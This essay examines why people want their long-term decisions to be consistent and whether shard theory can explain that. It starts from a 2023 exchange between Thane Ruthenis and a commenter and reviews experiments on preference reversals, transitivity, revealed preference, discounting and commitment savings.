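# Why people want their long-term decisions to be consistent, and what a theory of value formation must add to explain it

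## What is the drive for consistency, and why is it a puzzle?

People often try to settle large questions, such as which career to follow or whom to marry, and then to act on the answer for years. Consistency over time means acting in line with one's earlier choices or plans unless something relevant has changed. A surgeon who gives up operating because her hands have begun to shake is not being inconsistent, but one who resigns after a bad week and wants the job back after a good one is. Economists and psychologists have long asked whether people meet this standard. Why people hold themselves to it is a question about value formation, the process by which a person or other agent comes to have the values it acts on.

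Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend), raised the second question in May 2023, in the comments on his essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. A commenter had complained that the essay relied on a chain of blog posts with no foundation. Ruthenis replied that he based his picture of the mind on familiar facts about people. For example, he said, people don't want to swing wildly between careers or possible spouses. They want to work out what they want and then act on it over the long term. He added that even when they allow for changing their minds, they do so steadily, by securing freedom, options and resources for their future selves.

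Ruthenis then used this to argue against a rival account, shard theory, in which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner explain how human values grow out of learning from reward. He wrote that, "last I checked", shard theory would not "naturally predict" the drive "out-of-the-box". To explain the drive, he argued, a shard theorist would have to add structure until the theory more or less replicated Ruthenis's own model.

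The commenter was not impressed by the example, because people struggle to be consistent and so biology is probably not strongly optimised for it. But ideas about how to decide consistently were probably useful, so the commenter suggested that culture may have supplied them, much as software makes better use of hardware that is hard to change. Ruthenis roughly agreed.

That brief reply concedes a lot. If people pick up the ideal of a steady life from parents, teachers and novels, then perhaps a mind that learns from reward can acquire it without any extra machinery, as long as society approves of steadiness. But one shouldn't conclude much from an offhand reply, and neither side had brought any evidence. Ruthenis guessed that surveys existed in which people report wanting to be consistent, but admitted that he had not collected them.

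The commenter also worried more generally that a theory with more than ten parts will probably fail even if each part is 90% certain. (Ten independent parts would all hold with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.) Ruthenis objected that many of his claims stand on their own. He was right about this one, because anyone can check whether people want to be consistent without first accepting a theory of how minds plan.

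### Four claims that the exchange runs together

Part of the trouble is that the two of them were not discussing the same thing. The exchange contains at least four claims:

- People want to be consistent.
- People are consistent.
- People keep their options open, that is, they choose so that more alternatives stay available later, even at a present cost.
- People keep their options open consistently, as a steady policy and not on a whim.

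Ruthenis claimed that people want their long-term decisions to be consistent, and the commenter denied that their decisions are consistent in practice. Both can be right. Inconsistent decisions show that people often fail to act on this wish, wherever it comes from. The wish could still be strong and partly biological, like the drive to walk in a toddler who falls over all day.

The wish may not be universal either. Riggle's *The Eras Tour Through Life* describes the philosopher Galen Strawson's distinction between "Diachronics", who experience their lives as a continuous story, and "Episodics", who experience a series of fairly disconnected present moments. Strawson counts himself among the Episodics and thinks the storytelling habit is a matter of temperament. Psychologists measure people's sense of continuity by showing them seven pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees and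 asking which pair best describes how similar and connected they feel to themselves in ten years' time. According to Knowable Magazine's *Self-continuity*, the answers range from almost no overlap to almost complete overlap. Older people and members of East Asian cultures tend to feel more continuity, while people struggling with depression, poverty or childhood trauma tend to feel less connected to their future selves. Feeling close to one's future self is not the same as wanting to keep to one's plans, and an Episodic might keep promises scrupulously. Still, these differences suggest that many people, but not everyone, want their decisions to be consistent, and that the strength of this wish varies.

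Of the four claims, the one about keeping options open consistently is the hardest to test. Someone who stays in one profession for forty years is consistent, but someone who changes profession every five years can pass for consistent too, if an observer decides that her aim all along was flexibility. Unless we can tell a policy of flexibility from drifting, no one's life could count as evidence against the claim. One way to tell would be to check whether a person gives up roughly similar amounts for similar amounts of freedom on different occasions, as we should expect from someone with a real policy but not from a drifter.

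Ruthenis also wanted the observation to support a more ambitious hypothesis, that complex minds want their utilities to be coherent. A set of preferences is coherent if it satisfies the axioms of rational choice. One such axiom is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers law to medicine and medicine to teaching to also prefer law to teaching. A person's preferences could be coherent every day but change every month, and she would then struggle to finish medical school. So evidence that people care about sticking to their plans is not yet evidence that they care about the axioms.

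The commenter's own counterexample involves a similar mix-up. The commenter pointed out that someone who prefers pizza to hot dogs won't choose pizza every time merely to keep the ordering consistent. That is true, but a person who ate pizza yesterday is in a different situation today, and wanting a change breaks no plan and no axiom. The example is still useful because almost nobody minds being erratic about lunch, while a great many people would mind being equally erratic about marriage, and a drive for consistency as such ought to cover both.

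### When commitment and open options pull apart

Suppose a woman of twenty-five has decided to become a surgeon. She could spend her savings on a year of specialised training, which would improve her chances of a good post but be worth little outside surgery. Or she could keep the money, which would let her retrain for another career if surgery turns out to be a mistake.

If people want to act on their earlier choices, she should pay for the training, but if they want to leave their future selves free, she should keep the savings. Ruthenis's description of human beings fits both decisions, so we can't use it to predict which she will make. She can't both spend the same savings now and keep them, though the two aims conflict only in part, because a medical degree would give her some options as well as rule others out, and savings would also help her as a surgeon.

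There is also no agreed standard of reason that would settle the matter for her. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, treats a person's past and future selves rather like other people with a claim on her decision. She must give some weight to her future selves, because the decision affects them, and to her past selves, if she owes them gratitude for sacrifices. The essay leaves open how much weight each should get. On this view, a surgeon could carry on partly for the sake of the student she once was, who gave up her twenties, or decide that she owes that student nothing more, without making a mistake in either case. An observer who sees someone abandon a plan therefore cannot call it a failure of consistency without knowing what changed and whose interests the person was weighing.

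### Learning from reward, in one example

In reinforcement learning, whatever led to more reward than expected becomes more likely to be repeated. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, uses a friend's smile as an example, and a few invented numbers show how it works.

A man tells a friend a joke and she smiles, which his brain registers as a reward of 1. He had expected little. His learned value for joking with her, meaning his current estimate of the future reward that follows from doing it, stood at 0.2. The gap between what he got and what he expected is the prediction error, here 0.8. Learning consists of moving the estimate part of the way towards the result:

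prediction error = reward + γ × (learned value of what comes next) − (old learned value)

new learned value = old learned value + α × prediction error

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and nothing significant follows the smile, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 after the first smile and to 0.8 after the second. The errors shrink as he comes to expect the smile.

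Sending the text message that invites her out brings no reward in itself, but it leads to an evening of joking, which by now has a learned value of 0.8. If the message began with a value of zero, the prediction error is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and its value rises to 0.36. Value thus spreads backwards from the smile to the steps before it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those steps to strengthen (the joke, the decision to go out, the choice of café). It is hard because many things happen before any given smile.

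Another ingredient is the world-model, the agent's internal picture of how things are and what would follow from its actions. It allows the man to imagine next Saturday with his friend and feel drawn to it today.

A shard is an influence on decisions. Past reward builds it, and certain contexts activate it. In CHAI's example, the man acquires a friendship shard. Each time this shard leads to reward, it becomes more likely to activate in similar circumstances, according to the forum wiki entry *Shard Theory*.

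The two formulas contain terms for the reward, the expectation and the value of what comes next, but none for whether today's choice agrees with last year's. They still predict some steady behaviour when circumstances are steady. If the friend keeps smiling, for example, he will keep inviting her. The puzzle is why people care about being consistent. A man can go to the same café every morning because the coffee is good, without caring about being a person who goes there. The would-be surgeon, by contrast, imagines a future in which she has drifted out of medicine, and the thought bothers her.

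The puzzle is sharpest in the kind of decision Ruthenis had in mind, such as choosing a career. *Broad Picture of Human Values*, his 2022 summary of shard theory, describes this as a choice between models of the future, decided by a "popularity contest" among the shards. Different contexts activate different shards, so a person might prefer surgery on Monday in the hospital and music on Saturday among musicians. It isn't obvious why someone built this way should be bothered by the discrepancy. Shard theorists have a partial answer, which Ruthenis includes in his summary, that some shards work against changes to the person's own values. But resistance to losing particular values may not amount to a general wish to be consistent.

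### Two meanings of "added structure"

When Ruthenis says that shard theory needs added structure, he could mean either of two things, and they have very different consequences.

A theory of adult minds must sometimes mention things that ordinary learning produces. Nobody is born literate, for example, but literate adults can't help reading the word "red" when they see it, and a good explanation of their behaviour has to mention that they can read. A newborn's sucking reflex, by contrast, is present in the nervous system from birth, so a theory that allowed only for learning would be wrong about it. There are also cases in between, since genes might make some things much easier to learn than others without supplying the things themselves.

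Ruthenis's writings mostly point to a structure that learning could produce, though they don't rule out an inborn one. He proposes adding a planner, a general ability to find actions that reach a stated goal in the world-model. *Value Formation*, which sets out his model, leaves open whether evolution, the training of a neural network, or the brain's reward circuitry builds the planner. It requires only an unintelligent process that makes small improvements. It also says that merging an agent's many goals into fewer "might be a hard-wired" objective, which sounds inborn, although on his own terms learning could have done the wiring. *Broad Picture of Human Values* had allowed that the planner might be separate from the shards or might consist of advanced shards that specialise in making plans. In the replies under his 2023 essay, he suggested that general intelligence appears once enough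 shards and concepts have accumulated and some component of the system takes on a new use.

If people learn the planner as they learn to read, Pope and Turner's theory is weakened only a little. They can say that it describes how learning works and that a planner is one of the things people learn. Ruthenis would still be right that nobody can explain the drive for consistency without mentioning the planner. If people have to be born with the planner, or with a taste for consistency, the theory is weakened more, because Pope and Turner hold that the genome supplies a general learning process and some fairly crude rewards, and that most of what people value comes later.

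In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with psychological and neuroscientific work on learning and, like Ruthenis, found something missing. The theory's emphasis on context held up reasonably well, since it resembles conditioning, but the theory did not address "top-down influences" that may make value learning less local. Like Ruthenis's criticism, this one does not settle where the missing part comes from, since people might learn the top-down influences too.

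A third place to look for the missing part is outside the individual. In a theoretical paper on the ultimate values that people pursue, Rigoli asks what inbuilt emotional processes and learning each contribute, and what role society plays in the learning. Ruthenis and the commenter raised the same three candidates without separating them. *The Roots of Rationality*, a review that spans several disciplines, divides them more finely into six processes that can make behaviour adaptive. Thinking, learning and development happen within a person, while market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution happen across populations. The review argues that researchers usually study these processes separately and end up with narrow explanations. Several of them could contribute to a person's wish to stick to their plans.

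### What an explanation has to do

Suppose the surgeon in training leaves in her fourth year after swearing to finish. A shard theorist can say that her shards for sleep and family had grown stronger. Ruthenis can say that the planner lost control, since he grants that it is sometimes overruled or not engaged at all. A believer in an inborn drive can say that the drive is weak in some people, and the commenter can point to stubborn hardware. Each of them could have explained her staying just as easily.

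Each of these accounts explains the drive only if its supporters predict in advance who will stay, who will leave and when. The planner account can meet this requirement if its supporters first specify what disengages the planner. If tiredness and distraction do, people should lapse more often when they are tired or distracted and less often when they have time to think. An account based on reward alone would suggest that commitment follows the recent rewards of the work, so a run of bad months would weaken it even in someone with plenty of time to reflect.

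The drive for consistency has some features that make it hard to explain. People who care about consistency in a career do not care about it when choosing lunch. Many people sincerely want to keep to plans that they later abandon. Some people seem to feel little connection with their future selves. A correct explanation must allow for the fact that people want consistency more than they achieve it, and that some of them are bothered when they fail.

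The commenter proposed a further standard for theories of machine learning that applies equally well here. The commenter would have changed their mind if Ruthenis's model predicted a widespread phenomenon that puzzles most people, and every other model either predicted it less accurately or was more complicated. A mind with a planner, an inborn taste for consistency and a culture that praises steadiness could produce almost any life history, so fitting the known facts is very little evidence for such an account. Each extra part needs to make at least one correct prediction that learning from reward would have got wrong.

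## Do people choose consistently, and do they want to?

Most of the evidence on whether people choose consistently comes from small choices between bets. An experimenter can offer someone the same two bets twice within an hour, before her circumstances change, but can't repeat a decision like whom to marry in this way. These experiments mainly test coherence, and above all transitivity, which rules out preferences that run in a circle. In the laboratory, at least, whether people want to obey the axioms of coherence barely predicts whether they do.

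### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran three experiments with a total of 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. Students who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

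Lichtenstein interviewed one student who had done this. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points; otherwise he lost 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points; otherwise he lost 100. The bets are worth about 385 and 386 points on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that he chose B over A all three times, but bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and only 400, every time, for B. Going by his bids, he should prefer A to a gift of 450 points, and the gift to B. By transitivity he should then prefer A to B, but he kept choosing B. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah".

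This student made the same choice three times and named the same price for B three times, so a person can be steady over time and still break the axioms in the same way on every occasion. Economists also use "preference reversal" for cases where a delay changes someone's mind, but here only the question changed. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, whereas people who choose between two bets have no natural starting point, so the prize affects prices more than choices. They added that "one need not call this behavior irrational". Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, so the effect isn't limited to students.

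### Intransitive, or merely changeable?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky presented evidence that some people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when all they do is choose. One of his two tasks used simple money lotteries. Such a circle could arise in a row of lotteries where the odds improve slightly from each one to the next while the prize shrinks. Someone who ignores small differences in odds will prefer each lottery to the next because its prize is bigger. But the odds of the first and last lotteries differ too much to ignore, so she chooses the last over the first.

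The difficulty is that people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Tversky knew this, and Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, quote his remark that people "often choose x in some instances and y in others". He therefore worked with majorities. If p(a, b) is the probability that a person chooses a over b, his test was:

if p(a, b) ≥ 0.5 and p(b, c) ≥ 0.5, then p(a, c) ≥ 0.5

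Regenwetter and colleagues objected that someone can fail this test without having an intransitive preference. Suppose a woman's ranking of three options depends on her mood, and she is equally often in each of three moods. In the first she ranks them a, b, c, in the second b, c, a, and in the third c, a, b. She then chooses a over b two times in three and b over c two times in three, but a over c only one time in three. So she usually chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, although each of her rankings is transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that mixtures of transitive rankings could account for the data from many of them.

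Ranyard and Taylor write in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* that early replications supported Tversky, but later ones cast doubt on his lottery result. *Risky Decision Making* lists several recent attempts that failed to reproduce the pattern he found.

People may be more transitive than psychologists once believed, but this defence of transitivity relies on the assumption that their rankings keep changing. The example of the woman with three moods therefore gives little support to the claim that human beings are built for steady long-term decisions.

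### A test on Dutch households

Economists use a more demanding test, based on how people divide a budget. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists infer that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket would also have left her with money to spare, they infer that she likes the first strictly more. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of her choices implies that she likes A at least as much as B, none of her choices implies that she likes B strictly more than A.

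Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied this test to a panel of Dutch households, 1,182 of them according to the blog post *Who is rational?* (2011). In each of 25 rounds, each person divided tokens between a blue and a red account, knowing that chance would decide which account paid out. The computer drew a new budget line for every round, so a token might add many points to an account in one round and few in the next.

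Suppose a woman can have up to 100 points in blue or up to 50 in red, or a mixture in proportion, and she takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits are swapped, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In each round, the mixture she chose in the other round would have used only 80% of her budget (in the first round, 40/100 + 20/50 = 0.8), so she could have had that mixture and more points besides. No fixed taste for points could explain both choices. Economists commonly grade such a violation by how far they would have to shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears, in this case to 80%.

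The test is a strict check of consistency, but it doesn't measure whether choices are sensible. Someone who puts everything on blue in all 25 rounds passes perfectly, even though her whole payment depends on a coin toss.

Consistency scores varied a great deal. Choi and colleagues found higher scores among people with high incomes, people with more education, men and the young. Among households with similar current income, education and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth. This figure barely changed when they also controlled for past income, risk tolerance and personality.

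Nothing here shows that poorer households lost their money through contradictory choices, although a trader could in theory exploit someone with circular preferences by repeatedly leading her through the same cycle of trades and charging her at each step (a "money pump"). People who take care over token allocations may simply take care over their savings too, and wealthier people may also get more practice at dividing up budgets.

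Older people scored lower on this test, although they have a stronger sense of continuity. Whatever makes people feel they will be the same person in ten years doesn't seem to be what keeps their token allocations consistent, which is a reason not to treat all kinds of consistency as one trait.

### What people do when they see the rule

The statistician Leonard Savage, who built much of the standard theory of rational choice, broke its rules when he first answered a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. He then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's Response to Allais as Broomean Reasoning*.

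A lottery with 100 numbered tickets illustrates the puzzle. The first choice is between a certain million and a gamble in which tickets 1–10 pay five million, ticket 11 pays nothing and the rest pay one million. Many people take the certain million. The second choice is between a gamble that pays one million on tickets 1–11 and one that pays five million on tickets 1–10, with nothing on the other tickets. Many of the same people now choose the gamble for five million. Within each problem, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options, and for tickets 1–11 the two problems are identical. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore the tickets that make no difference, and anyone who does so must make the same choice both times.

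In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would change their minds as Savage had. They gave people a version of the puzzle, presented an argument for the opposite choice, and let them choose again. Violating the principle remained the most common pattern. The study had only 29 subjects and used hypothetical money, but Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom Now?*, repeated it with 147 people and real payments, and most violations again persisted after people were given the argument for the principle.

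In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, about the rules before showing them any lotteries to choose from. Coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries, and for each of six rules people decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. For example, if someone signed up to transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C, they would automatically get A rather than C. Any decision might determine a person's pay, which gave people a reason to answer sincerely. Everyone then made 33 choices among lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to get people to break such rules. Afterwards, the experimenters showed people every clash between a rule they had endorsed and the choices they had made. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it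 was.

On average, about 85% of participants wanted to follow each of the six rules, and 83% wanted to follow transitivity. The rule closest to consistency over time is the one Nielsen and Rehbeck call "consistency", which 85% wanted to follow. It requires anyone who picks one lottery over another to do so every time.

Wanting a rule did not help people obey it. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it on 30% of occasions and those who had not did so on 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. What endorsers did on seeing their violations depended on the rule:

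| Rule | Violations shown | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the clash | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| "Consistency" | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |

Under independence, a close relative of the sure-thing principle, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not reverse a preference between them. Under dominance, people should take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given sum. Dominance was the most popular rule, but 85% of the people who endorsed it then broke it at least once.

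The table partly reconciles Nielsen and Rehbeck's results with Slovic and Tversky's. Slovic and Tversky tested the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence, one of the rules that people were least willing to change their choices for. People corrected themselves far more readily when the rule was simple and the clash was obvious. Effort also matters. In a version of the experiment that charged people a dollar for choosing for themselves, they left 33% of the clashes unrevised at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

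### How much of the wish does the experimenter create?

An experimenter who explains a rule to someone and then shows her that she has broken it is practically inviting her to correct herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck anticipated this and included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". On average, only about one person in ten accepted each opposite rule, so people were not just agreeing to whatever rule they were shown.

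In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) responded to a complaint that the silly rules may have made the sensible ones look better. They ran a new version without the silly rules in Bonn, with 237 people, mainly students. They also called the decision rules "choice assistants" and let everyone revise all the choices that bore on a rule together, whether or not any of them clashed with it. Without the silly rules, 68% still wanted transitivity, down from 83% in the earlier version. Removing those rules probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the wording and the subjects differed too.

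How people responded to their violations changed much more. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing and obeying the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional (73% for transitivity).

They had deliberately picked lotteries in which the wish to avoid regret gives people a reason to break the rules. In one set, the first lottery offers a 40% chance of €24 and otherwise pays €5. The second offers a 70% chance of €14 and otherwise pays €3, and the third always pays €9. A single draw decides all three payments, so people can see what they would have won with another choice. Someone who hates to miss out might take the second over the first, for fear of getting €5 when she could have had €14. She might take the third over the second,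 for fear of getting €3 when she could have had €9, and then the first over the third, for fear of getting €9 when she could have had €24. Her preferences go in a circle, and she can give a sensible reason for every step. When three economists offered half-sized versions of these lotteries to 100 people in 1991, 21 of them chose in this circle.

Still, "intentional" is a strong word for some of this behaviour. It covers a person who never wanted the rule, broke it and then changed nothing, whether she had firm convictions or just wanted to finish. Herweg and colleagues reply that people changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, against 3% of the mistakes, so not all of them were just trying to finish. But in about 70% of the intentional cases, people did not change their minds. The intentional share also depends on whom one counts. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only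 at people who had endorsed a rule beforehand. When Herweg and colleagues did the same with their own data, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%. The two teams disagree partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only the rule's supporters, while Herweg and colleagues studied everyone.

In a replication with 451 people, *Reconsidering Mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules. But it found that people treat their violations as mistakes only for transitivity and for the rule that an extra option should not change one's preference between the others. It found no such evidence for the other four rules, including the one that Nielsen and Rehbeck call "consistency". The paper suggests that people may fail to recognise violations of the harder rules even with prompting. So it would be rash to rely on the 79% in the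 table.

Nielsen and Rehbeck themselves provide the best evidence that prompting matters. They ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite. A quarter of the participants adopted the opposite rule, and when they broke it, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, the same rate as for independence. Low scorers on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the rule, while high scorers did the two about equally often. If people corrected their choices because they had seen the logic of the rule, we would expect better reasoners to be more inclined to do so, and we would expect corrections to be more common for a sensible rule than for its opposite.

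Some of these people were no doubt confused or obliging. But people may also have been trying to stick to something they had agreed to a few minutes earlier, whatever its merits, much as they sometimes come to like a thing more because they chose it. This possibility matters more for long-term decisions. It would mean that they wanted consistency over time rather than coherence, which is close to the drive that Ruthenis described.

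People seem to become somewhat more consistent just by reconsidering their choices. Herweg and colleagues review several experiments in which people revisited their earlier choices without any explanation of the axioms, and overall their choices moved closer to the standard theory. This could be because people care about being consistent, or only because they make fewer slips the second time.

### From lotteries to lives

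Researchers can measure the wish to be consistent more directly with a questionnaire. Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published the Preference for Consistency scale in 1995. *A Validation Study of the Preference for Consistency Scale* (Nail et al., 2001) describes the scale as a measure of the value some people place on characteristics such as stability, predictability and reliability. Researchers use it to separate people who care a good deal about these things from people who don't.

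The difference can affect what people do. Salespeople and charities sometimes make a small request before a larger one, hoping that a person who agrees once will agree again. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) notes that earlier researchers found this tactic worked better on people with a strong preference for consistency. Such people will stand by a small "yes" even when they have to give something up. None of the axioms requires this, because a person can coherently sign a petition and refuse to give money. Predictability and reliability also matter a lot to other people, so a high score may partly express a wish to be someone others can count on.

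People seem to be somewhat able to judge how stable their own attitudes are. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* introduces an 11-item scale on which people rate this stability, and high scorers' attitudes changed less over a delay, across several topics. In the lottery experiments, by contrast, wanting a rule did not predict obeying it. However, the attitude scale measures how stable people think their attitudes are, which they can report without considering stability a virtue.

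We can infer little from these studies about decisions like a career or a marriage. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects spent about an hour in the laboratory and earned about $14. They saw their contradictory choices side by side on a screen, with the rule above them. A doctor who drifts out of medicine over six years never sees her choices laid out that way, and she can say, often truthfully, that her circumstances changed. Only the Dutch wealth result connects small choices to how a life turns out, and it concerns savings, not whether people kept to their plans.

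Nielsen and Rehbeck mention that researchers could use their method to study dynamic consistency, the rule that people should carry out a plan when the time comes, but it was not among their six rules. To test it on careers, researchers would have to ask people at twenty-five which rules they want to live by, then show them at thirty-five which of their choices broke those rules.

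## Do people hold to their long-term plans?

To find out whether people carry out their plans, researchers have to ask people twice, once long before the moment of action and again when it arrives. The failure they know best is impatience, where people intend to wait for a better reward but take a lesser one as soon as it becomes available.

### Changing one's mind as the moment approaches

Under exponential discounting, each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage, so a person's preference between two dated rewards doesn't change as the dates approach. Suppose a woman who discounts by 10% a day can have either $50 on day 10 or $100 on day 12. On day 0, the $100 is worth 100 × 0.9^12, or about $28, to her, and the $50 is worth 50 × 0.9^10, or about $17. By day 10, the values have risen to $81 and $50. The larger reward is still worth 1.62 times as much as the smaller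 one, because each passing day raises both values in the same proportion. Someone who discounted by 30% a day would be impatient enough to prefer the $50, but she would prefer it from the start.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A after a delay of D days is worth

value = A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply value falls. Real people are usually far more patient than someone with a k of 1 per day, but it keeps the arithmetic simple:

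| Day on which she judges | $100 on day 12 | $50 on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 17 |
| 9 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 33 | 50 |

For more than a week she plans to wait for the $100. On day 9 she is indifferent, and on day 10 she takes the $50, although she has learned nothing new and the rewards have not changed.

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz analysed the problem of a planner whose later self will not follow the plan. Over the next two decades, psychologists studying animals proposed hyperbolic discounting formulas, and George Ainslie built an account of human self-control on them. Economists often use a simpler version called present bias, in which everything that isn't immediate loses a fixed share of its value, perhaps 30%, on top of any ordinary discounting.

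### Did she change her mind, or did her circumstances change?

Many experimenters have asked people, on a single day, whether they would rather have $100 now or $110 in a week, and whether they would rather have $100 in four weeks or $110 in five. If someone chooses the $100 in the first pair and the $110 in the second, the experimenters predict that in four weeks she will prefer to take the $100 immediately.

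Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, pointed out that a person's answers on a single day don't by themselves show that she is inconsistent over time. He distinguished three properties of her preferences. They are stationary if, on a given day, her ranking of two payments depends only on their sizes and the gap between them, not on how far off they are. They are time invariant if she ranks a payment now against one a week later the same way today as she will next month. They are time consistent if she ranks $100 in week 4 against $110 in week 5 the same way whenever she is asked. Any two of these properties imply the third, so inferring inconsistency from non-stationary answers on one day requires assuming time invariance.

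A student who is short of cash until her grant arrives takes $100 today rather than wait a week for more, but she plans to wait the extra week when she has the same choice next month. If she does wait then, she has followed her plan, so her preferences are time consistent, although they are neither stationary nor time invariant. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that a failure of stationarity is no loss, because time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

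To test all three properties, Halevy ran an experiment in the weekly tutorials of first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, so nobody had to make a special trip to collect the money. Students chose between $100 and sums from $99 to $110 paid a week later, first with the $100 available immediately and then with it available in four weeks. Four weeks later, when the delayed $100 had become immediate, they chose again. A coin toss decided whether their old or new choices for that week would count.

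Of the 117 students he analysed, 56 (48%) gave exactly the same answer in week 4 as they had given in advance. Counting answers within a dollar raises the share to almost 60%. Of the 61 whose answers changed, 37 had become more impatient, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, and 24 had become more patient. A split this uneven could easily be due to chance. Only three of the 117 fitted the textbook account completely, showing present bias on the first day and the same attitude to immediate money a month later.

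Some of the apparent inconsistency may have come from students needing money right away. In at least one of the two sessions, 25 students chose the immediate $100 over every later sum on offer, and only four of them had the same attitude to immediate money both times. Halevy suspected that these 25 were short of cash. That is a relevant change of circumstances, so changing their answers because of it would not be inconsistent in the sense used here. The share of students who stuck exactly to their earlier answers rises to 55% without these 25.

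About half of the students were consistent over four weeks, but it is less clear that they were trying to be. A student who weighs the same two sums in the same way twice will give the same answer twice, whether or not she cares about consistency. Halevy made it hard to be consistent for show, since neither the students nor the experimenter in the room could see the earlier answers. In a second version with 59 students, he didn't tell them that they would face the same choices again, and 42% still gave exactly the same answers. But he conceded that a student might remember her earlier answers and stick to them as a kind of private commitment, and that his method would count her as consistent. She would be treating the question as settled, which is what plans are for in the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory. She would have the drive that Ruthenis described, but the experiment can't distinguish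 her from a student who is consistent without trying to be.

### People are worse at planning work

Money is an odd thing to be impatient about, because a student who receives $100 today needn't spend it today. An unpleasant task, however, takes effort on the day it is done. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) therefore asked people to divide tasks between dates and later let them divide the tasks again. People showed considerably more present bias about this work than about money in a companion study, where their choices were close to consistent. Those who put off more work than they had planned were also more likely to want a binding commitment, which suggests that some of them knew they tended to put work off.

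Halevy was not convinced by the contrast. In the main study of work, people made their first decisions in a laboratory and their later ones online. The early and late decisions also had different probabilities of being carried out, and he argued that this alone could produce inconsistency. When the experimenters removed that difference in a replication, the gap between planned and later work was significant only where postponing work meant doing much more of it.

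Uncertain rewards may also have hidden some of the temptation in earlier experiments. Experimenters commonly pick one of a person's decisions at random and carry out only that one, so even an immediate reward isn't certain. Reddinger (2025) designed a study to avoid this problem. Workers divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. They showed far more present bias when the consequence was certain. If that holds up, many earlier experiments understated how badly people keep to their plans, though this study tested only very short plans, made two days ahead.

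People may postpone work because they are too optimistic about their future free time, as well as because they are impatient. An experiment by the economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors, also with real tasks, ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency, and its results were compatible with optimism. A man who always expects to have a free afternoon next week will keep postponing his tax return, however patient he is. His preferences stay the same, but he misjudges his schedule every week. The researchers suggest that showing people their own past choices could help.

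### Locking money away

People who notice that they abandon their plans, and dislike this, should sometimes be willing to give up the freedom to abandon them. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) with a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank offered 710 of its clients an account from which they could not withdraw money until they reached a date or a savings total that they had chosen. The account paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary one, so a client who wanted only to save had no financial reason to prefer it.

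In all, 202 clients (28%) opened one, usually to save for a celebration or school fees. Most also bought a locked box for small change. Only the bank had the key, although anyone could have broken the box open.

A month earlier, Ashraf and colleagues had asked clients to choose between 200 pesos today and 300 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Women who were impatient in the first choice and patient in the second were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. There was no clear link among men. The opposite pattern of answers did not predict who would open an account, so the first pattern seems to reflect something other than carelessness.

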